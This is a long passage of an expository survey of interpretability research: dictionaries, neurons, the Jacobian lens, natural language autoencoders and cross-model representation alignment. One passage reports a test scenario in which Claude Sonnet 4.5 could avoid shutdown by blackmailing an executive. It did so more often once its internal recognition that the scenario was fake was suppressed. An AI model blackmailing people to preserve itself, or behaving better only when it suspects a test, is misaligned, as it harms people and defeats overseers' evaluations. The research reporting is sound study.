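A rebuilt vector leaves out information that can matter a great deal to the model. Researchers measure this with the loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token), which is lower for better models. A 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that replacing the vectors at a single layer with rebuilt ones would typically make the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Reports often hid this by treating equal increases in loss as equally bad. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because strong models need far more training to lower their loss by the same amount.

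Leo Gao mostly agreed but also wanted to judge dictionaries by how well people can explain when each entry is active. Neel Nanda replied that losses are hard to convert into amounts of training, and guessed that the autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. A rough summary of a vector may be enough to find a feature worth testing. It is less suitable for tracing a whole computation, which requires rebuilt vectors at many layers.

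The entries also depend on how researchers train the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split an entry for "bridges" into separate entries for famous bridges, road bridges and so on. An entry can also fail to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover, which researchers call absorption. For example, an entry for words beginning with "s" may not activate on "short" because a separate entry for "short" activates instead.

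Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how much changes when training starts from different random numbers. They used transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. This table shows how many features reappeared in a second training run, and how many of those closely matched a single neuron:

| Dictionary size | Features that reappeared | Of those, matched a neuron |
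|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

At the largest size, only about 2% of the features reappeared, though they produced 14% of the activity. Many of the others were still interpretable. Two runs may divide the same material differently, in which case a single dictionary can't be the definitive list of the model's concepts.

Sparse autoencoders can produce dictionaries that look meaningful even when the network has random weights and has learned nothing. Several other methods can also produce plausible explanations of such networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

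As with probes, one reason is that random weights pass on the input tokens, so a dictionary can contain an entry for a particular word whether the network is trained or random. This undermines general scores for how interpretable a dictionary is. It is less of a problem for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because random weights would be very unlikely to assign the same direction to the bridge's names in several languages and to its photograph.

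Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) also found that dictionaries did no better than the simpler method of logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because someone has to choose a property and label examples of it before training one. A dictionary needs no labels and can find things nobody was looking for, as it did with the calendar circles.

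### Looking at neurons again

Neurons in most current models are slightly more complicated than the ones described earlier. Each takes two dot products with its input, applies a function to the first that turns negative values into nearly zero, and multiplies the result by the second. This product is the neuron's activation, and it can be negative because the second dot product can be. If the neuron's output vector is w, an activation of 3 adds 3w to the residual stream and an activation of −3 subtracts 3w. Researchers often count the two signs, or poles, as separate features.

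*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons with learned features put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. Those comparisons used an MLP layer's output, which is the sum of what all its neurons add. The individual numbers in that sum have no special role. Using each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

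In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". With a better method of finding the relevant neurons, about 200 of them were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, even with the other neurons fixed at their average activations. That circuit is about as small as one built from dictionary entries. In another task, small groups of neurons linked a city to its state, as a step toward naming the state's capital. Changing their activations changed the model's answer.

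Dictionary features often match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder feature as a match if the directions it reads and adds each have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron, far higher than chance would produce. In late layers, matching features produced 58% of the activity in the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested and 83% in the largest.

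They also found that dictionaries are still better at detecting two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, they looked for the dictionary feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the best feature contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for the best neuron. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20%. Neurons that match dictionary features are also much rarer in early layers. These results, together with the neuron that fired on six phrases, are probably the best remaining evidence that unrelated features share neurons when there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

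### The case that networks are "already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire withdrew a famous piece of evidence for superposition that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019. In the image network InceptionV1, a neuron for cars seemed to pass its information to several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing "car" in an unusual combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination.

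Cammarata also retrained the network with some standard improvements to the design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained version. Across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had broad neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, one would expect the smaller networks to have neurons that combine cars with unrelated things.

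That is good evidence about one family of image networks, but language models need separate tests. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some odd combinations make sense once you know how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

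Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called "experts". Switching off all but the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than their others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

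AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description can pass it while missing a rare second role. A harder test was to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulations undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100% is the most that such a method could undo.

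### A neuron that adds "John"

A neuron can look polysemantic because it responds to unrelated inputs, yet make the same contribution each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John), and in both cases it makes "John" more likely.

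An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". The sign of the activation also matters, because the gate opens only when the activation is negative. The vector that promotes "John" is therefore −w, and interpreting w itself would be misleading.

Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens to read the vectors that neurons add. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons without being stored in unrelated ones.

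The 1% figure is consistent with the older findings about inputs, because a neuron could fire on many unrelated subjects and still promote only "John". A single output also isn't always a single concept in the ordinary sense. John the Evangelist and the password cracker John the Ripper share little besides a name, so this neuron's function is to help predict a word.

In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this difference if neurons' outputs are easier to interpret than their inputs.

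### Why the two sides still disagree

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as unrelated. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. One researcher may call that a single subject with loosely connected examples, and another may count several subjects. Some of the neuron's other activations made sense only after Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat".

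Weak activations are hard to dismiss because there are so many of them. Suppose 320 neurons have an activation of 1 and another 3,776 have 0.1, and their output vectors all have length 1 and random directions. Together, the strong neurons add a vector of length about 18, and the weak ones add one of length about 6. The weak activations might also store features. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier attempt to design neurons that discourage superposition. Its developers came to suspect that an extra normalisation step, which restored the model's performance, had also allowed superposition to return through small activations.

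Goodfire answers that the model performs nearly as well without the weak activations. If its loss was 2, a 2.9% rise lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. Even a rise this small could correspond to a lot of training, by Bushnaq's argument.

The result also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear function, there would be far too many to check by hand. Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

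The router may make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire studied, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

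The choice of text could also matter, because a neuron that does one thing in ordinary prose might do another in different kinds of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

### Superposition in the stream

Even if every neuron had one clear function, the residual stream could still contain superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, and each adds a vector to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another. This is a strong reason to expect overlap, though it doesn't prove that the stream holds more than 4,096 separate features, because many neurons probably add similar or related things.

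Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that if the neurons used it too, interference would add too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

The new findings are about neurons, so they don't refute the idea that the residual stream is a semantic space whose directions carry meaning. The findings give researchers a better way to test whether a model computes with those directions, because a neuron's output vector is part of the model, while a dictionary entry is a second network's approximation. They also suggest that some of those directions stand for words to predict, like "John", rather than for the things the words refer to.

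## What do the vectors encode besides the meanings of words?

By the middle layers, the vector at "bank" can contain not just the word's sense but also the grammar of the sentence, facts about a person named in the text, the language of the passage, or a word the model will write a line later. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods for turning a vector into readable words, which have made this information much easier to find. Both methods miss some of what a vector contains, and one also sometimes describes things that aren't there.

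### Facts looked up in advance

The vectors also encode grammar. Llama 3.1 8B can continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" only because its vectors record that the subject is plural.

Names bring in facts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains how in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited to its research. The example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

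1. At "Jordan", attention adds a record that the previous token was "Michael".
2. MLP layers respond to this combination by adding facts about the man, such as "basketball" and "Chicago".
3. At "of", attention heads copy the fact about sport from "Jordan", which makes "basketball" the likely next token.

"Basketball" rarely comes straight after "Jordan", and the text up to that point doesn't show whether a sport or a city will be relevant later. The model stores both so that later positions can use either one.

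### Tracing the steps to an answer

Some facts matter only as a step towards another fact. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic followed such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called circuit tracing. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate those layers. Then, for one prompt at a time, they held the attention weights fixed, so that each feature affected later ones by simple multiplication and addition. This let them calculate how much every active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer, and draw the largest contributions as a graph.

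For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked "Dallas" to features for Texas, and those features to "Austin". The word "Texas" was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Because transcoders only approximate the model, the team also tested this step in the original model, where replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

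Circuit tracing also showed that Haiku plans rhymes. When it had to complete a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the team suppressed those features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead.

Each graph covers a single prompt and takes a lot of work to interpret. Reading a vector directly as words is much quicker, though it gives less detail about how the model computed it.

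### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens misses information that later layers still have to move into the directions the unembedding uses. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The team computed these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them to get one matrix, J, for each layer:

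J = average of (change in the final vector at position t′ ÷ small change in this layer's vector at position t)

probabilities = softmax(unembedding × normalised J*x*)

The average covers every position t′ from t onwards, so the lens shows which words a vector *x* tends to make the model output at position t or later.

In an earlier example, the vector at "bank" was (1, 1, 0.89), with "river" recorded only in the third number, and the logit lens gave 50:50 for "flooded" and "lent". Suppose a later neuron adds the third number to the first, but is active in only half of all texts. On average, a small rise in the third number then raises the first number of the final vector by half as much. A lens that applies this average effect turns the vector into (1.45, 1, 0.89), and the odds become 61:39 in favour of "flooded" if we ignore normalisation. In a text where the neuron is active, the model's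 own odds are 71:29. The lens detects the hidden "river" but misestimates its effect on the odds, because it applies the same average to every text.

Every token also has its own lens vector at each layer, which is the direction that makes the model more likely to output that token. In this example, the lens vector for "flooded" is (1, 0, 0.5).

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the next token. In between, they often include things found in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top reading was 21, then 42, and finally 49, the order the calculation requires. When it read search results that a tester had fabricated, the readings included "fake", "fraud" and "injection".

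### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses these words, the team swapped the amounts of two lens vectors within the model's vector and left the rest of it unchanged. If "spider" and "ant" were the first two axes, this would turn (3, 0.5, 7) into (0.5, 3, 7). For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Sonnet's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping in another word of the same kind produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

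Swapping the lens vectors for the two animals took effect earlier than swapping the two answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal before it computes the number of legs. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same layers.

A similar test worked for planned words. Sonnet completed a couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readings at the start of the line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme.

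The results for the language of a passage were more surprising. The team gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
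| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" was among the lens's readings in every task, but the model relied on it only when it had to name the language or reason about it. Apparently the model represents the passage's language in more than one way, and it stays fluent in Spanish by using something other than the representation the lens reads.

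Grammar works similarly. When a passage needed an adjective, Sonnet supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the readings only if Sonnet was asked for the part of speech. The number of characters in a line was also missing from the readings when Sonnet was only wrapping text. It appeared when Sonnet was asked for it, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where Sonnet broke its lines.

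Several computations can use the same representation. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The full test had four kinds of question each for countries, months, animals and number words, and the swap gave the fitting answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures involved words that were only weakly present beforehand. So it's well established that several computations can share one representation of a country, but not that concepts in general work this way.

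The vectors can also encode whether a situation seems real. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens readings before the model had written anything. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the team removed the lens vectors for such words. Nanda points out that removing a word's vector also makes the model less likely to write that word, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may reason differently afterwards. The change in behaviour therefore can't be confidently attributed only to removing what the model had silently recognised.

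### What the words leave out

In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors. Those 25 represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some of them stand for related words. After Sonnet had read only the word "shark", for example, its readings included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readings at any given comma, and only one or two in any single layer.

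Some of the other 90% also concerns meaning, although many of the sparse autoencoder features that the lens can't read concern syntax and bookkeeping. The team took Sonnet's vectors for particular concepts, subtracted the average for 100 others, and split what remained into a part that could be built from lens vectors and a part that couldn't. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variation, so the lens can't read most of what distinguished one concept from another.

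The small readable part has an outsized effect on the model's answers. Swapping only that part put the new concept in the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the other, much larger part.

To remove readable content altogether, the researchers deleted the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet still judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. With the most extensive deletion, however, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its summaries and translations became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Sonnet's performance on school maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

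### Limits of the lens

The lens can only identify concepts that have their own token. Nanda and two students found an example in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that could equally be prose, the lens's readings included single tokens meaning "what does this mean". Pushing the vectors away from these tokens made the model more likely to miss a pun or a rhyme. An English model might have the same representation, but the lens would miss it if no single English token expressed it.

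A list of words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the words are related, so the lens could give the same reading for a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog. Because the lens relies on averages and small changes, it can also give a wrong reading of a vector whose effect depends heavily on the particular text.

Nanda's group built the lens for Qwen from only 25 short texts and reproduced some of Anthropic's results, including those on multilingual prompts and typing errors. The poetry and arithmetic results didn't replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate words. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, since they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related anyway. The evidence for silent intermediate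 steps is therefore stronger for Claude than for language models in general.

### Is it a workspace?

Anthropic named the readable part of the vectors after global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems that work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the rest. Anthropic argues that the lens vectors play a similar role, because the model can report them, reason with them and use them for many tasks. The MLPs in the middle layers also amplify them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

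Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, are largely persuaded. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but also describe important differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, which they call ignition, and feedback loops then keep it active. A transformer processes each token in one pass through its layers, with no such loops. They suggest that the sequence of layers, and the text the model writes and then reads back, may partly make up for the missing loops.

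Dehaene and Naccache's doubts about ignition led Gurnee's team to run a new experiment. The team blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and varied the proportions. In early layers, the vector changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the vector for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the blend changed. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of limited capacity, but say it's unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

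Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI, write in the same collection as Nanda. They find strong evidence that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these belong to one connected system. Anthropic has not shown that Claude has the separate specialised modules that a workspace is supposed to link. They also point out that the lens selects vectors for their influence on the model's output, so these vectors might have wide influence even if they had little else in common.

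A commenter on LessWrong, replying to a post also called *A global workspace in language models*, welcomes the lens as a way of finding meaningful directions but denies that it reveals separate conscious-like and unconscious-like channels. The geometry partly supports this objection, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions, so together they can span the entire residual stream. Anthropic can distinguish a "J-space" only because it allows just a few lens vectors at a time.

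The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. This is a serious problem for using the lens to decide whether Claude is conscious. It matters less for what the vectors encode, because experiments can test that, and the spider swap could easily have left the answer at 8.

### Turning a vector into a paragraph

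Natural language autoencoders describe a vector in sentences, which can express relations that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training adjusts both to minimise

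average of (distance between the original and rebuilt vectors)²

The researchers first trained the two copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts, because without this step the descriptions were nonsense. They measured success by the share of variation explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for reproducing every vector exactly. This share was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 with further training.

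Descriptions of the vectors can reveal what a model has inferred about its user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers searched for a cause in its training data. They found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

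### When the description is wrong

The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Given a vector from a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it made such false claims at a substantial rate, and that further training didn't make them rarer. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than giving names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

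A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which the initial training used only implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt vectors almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This is possible because the verbaliser and the reconstructor only have to share a code. If the verbaliser always mentions volcanoes when a text is in French, the reconstructor can learn to treat volcanoes as a sign that the text is in French.

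Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the information wasn't hidden in the exact wording or order. But these changes wouldn't remove the volcano code, since a French translation would still mention volcanoes.

Checks that don't depend on reconstruction are therefore more convincing. For the carrot couplet, the verbaliser's description of Opus 4.6's vector at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's vector made "mouse" and "house" the most common rhymes. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

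The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have promoted that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. Opus had to give a random odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and it nearly always gave an even one. When the team edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, Opus gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention any particular number. The original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

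Circuit tracing can also be used to check these descriptions. In another test, Opus used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491, but it still reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before using the tool. A graph of the computation showed the same thing, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question. Descriptions like these are a good source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs to be tested separately.

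### Is "semantic" the right word?

In a semantic space, closeness and direction correspond to relations of meaning. Parts of the residual stream fit that definition well. When one swap replaces France's capital, language and continent with China's, it's reasonable to say the model represents a country.

Other contents of the vectors aren't semantic. The number of characters in a line describes layout, and the enormous numbers behind attention sinks have little to do with the text. Planned words are partly semantic, because "rabbit" has to fit the earlier mention of a carrot and also rhyme with "grab it".

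All of this information helps the model predict text, and meaning is only one kind of it. "Semantic" therefore fairly describes particular directions that researchers have tested, but it is misleading for the space as a whole. If the term covered everything in the vectors, on the grounds that even a character count is information about something, calling them semantic would add nothing to the statement that they carry information.

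## Do other models arrive at the same space, with or without attention?

Language models trained separately will have different vectors for "bank", and the vectors may not even have the same number of entries. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of two image networks, one of which stores a Persian cat as 512 numbers and the other as 2,048. The two spaces could still have the same layout, with cats near dogs and far from lorries. Researchers have found that layouts partly match, even when one model has seen only pictures and the other only text. They disagree about how much matches and why.

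### How to compare two spaces

Rotating a set of vectors can change every number in them without changing the distances between them. To compare two models, researchers therefore run the same items through both and compare how the items relate to one another in each space.

The simplest measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, you list its *k* nearest neighbours in both spaces, count the share that the two lists have in common, and average over all items. A second approach compares every pair of items. To compute centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, you subtract each space's average vector, make a table of all the dot products in each space, and take the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long vector. A third approach uses matched items to fit a map from one space to the other, then tests it on new items.

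Neighbour overlap can't detect how whole neighbourhoods are arranged, and a score based on all pairs can hide disagreement within them. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) illustrate both problems with 20 invented points in five groups. When they moved the groups without changing the points' arrangement within each group, the correlation between distances was 1.00 among near neighbours but only 0.14 over all pairs. When they kept the groups in place and shuffled the points inside them, the correlation was −0.16 among near neighbours and 0.93 over all pairs.

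A close match between two models' spaces is weaker evidence that they are similar if the map fitted between them is very flexible. A rotation preserves all distances, whereas an unrestricted linear map can stretch some directions and flatten others until the spaces match.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one representation of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the models would come to represent the world that produced them.

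Huh and colleagues' main experiment used images from Wikipedia and their captions. They processed the images with a vision model and the captions with a language model, then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in the first space with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the second. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the highest overlap was only about 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

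Huh and colleagues offered three reasons to expect convergence. A model that has to perform many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain learners choose vectors so that the dot product of two items equals, up to a constant, a measure of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. This is the same quantity behind the circle of months. In the idealised world it is the same for pictures and words, so the geometry is too. Real data doesn't meet that condition. They point out, for example, that it's hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

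### Translating without a dictionary

If two spaces have the same layout, it should be possible to translate between them without knowing which vectors match. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, takes vectors from two models, each given a different set of passages. It trains a translator to turn one model's vectors into vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the other model's. The translator is also trained to roughly recover the original vector when translating there and back, and to preserve similarities between passages.

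The researchers then checked how often a translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any other candidate. This table covers pairs of models built on different base networks:

| Test | Candidates | True match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

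The translator had trained only on the first kind of text, so the medical records were a hard test. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs. Most of these results are still far above the chance rate of one in several hundred or several thousand. Translation failed most clearly between CLIP and a text model called GTE, where the true match almost never ranked first in either direction.

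The ranking matters more here than the cosine between a translation and its target, because in a crowded space even a wrong answer can have a high cosine. For one pair of models, the translations had an average cosine of 0.87 with their targets, and the correct target ranked first for 95% of them. A simpler matching method reached an average cosine of 0.85, but the correct target almost never ranked first.

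*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a nearly pure rotation is enough. The method sorts each model's vectors into clusters, then matches clusters across the two models by comparing the similarities between clusters within each space. Suppose the clusters in one space are sport, games and cookery, with similarities of 0.8 between sport and games, 0.3 between sport and cookery, and 0.1 between games and cookery. In the other space, the similarities are 0.1 between P and Q, 0.3 between P and R, and 0.8 between Q and R. These similarities line up only if sport is matched with R, games with Q and cookery with P. The method then fits a rotation and refines it. Dar reports that this performs as well as vec2vec or better, using about 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million.

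This counts against a prediction from 2021. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* predicted that close neighbours such as "boat" and "ship" would match across spaces, but that the position of words for ships relative to words for trees would not. It concluded that a method relying on this global structure probably couldn't align two spaces in general. Dar's method relies on that structure in its first step, and it works for text models trained on broadly similar material.

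The match between pictures and text is much rougher. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., 2026) improved on Dar's method to align vision and language models without any paired images and text. On average, 15.4% of the candidates were closer than the true match, compared with 50% for random matching and 0.06% for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pairs. The original vec2vec did little better than chance. The new alignment still sorted photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, so it recovers the general subject of a picture but usually not the particular caption.

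### How much of the layout matches?

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the measures. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their table of dot products has large numbers on the diagonal and numbers near zero elsewhere. Two such tables look alike even if the spaces have nothing to do with each other. For two sets of *n* unrelated random vectors with *d* entries each, CKA comes to about

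1 ÷ (1 + *n*/*d*)

With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 for vectors with 768 entries and 0.89 for vectors with 8,192. Real vectors vary less evenly, which makes the effect smaller, but wider models can still score higher without being more similar. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers often report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

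In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the calculation many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data usually produced. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that the wider geometry converges.

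In a set of 1,024 items, however, even the nearest neighbours may be only loosely similar. The ten images nearest to a photograph of a car may simply be the only other vehicles in the set. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap fell much less between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between pictures and text stayed stable.

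They also tested whether the trend from 2024 continued with newer language models. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched the vision model more closely. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

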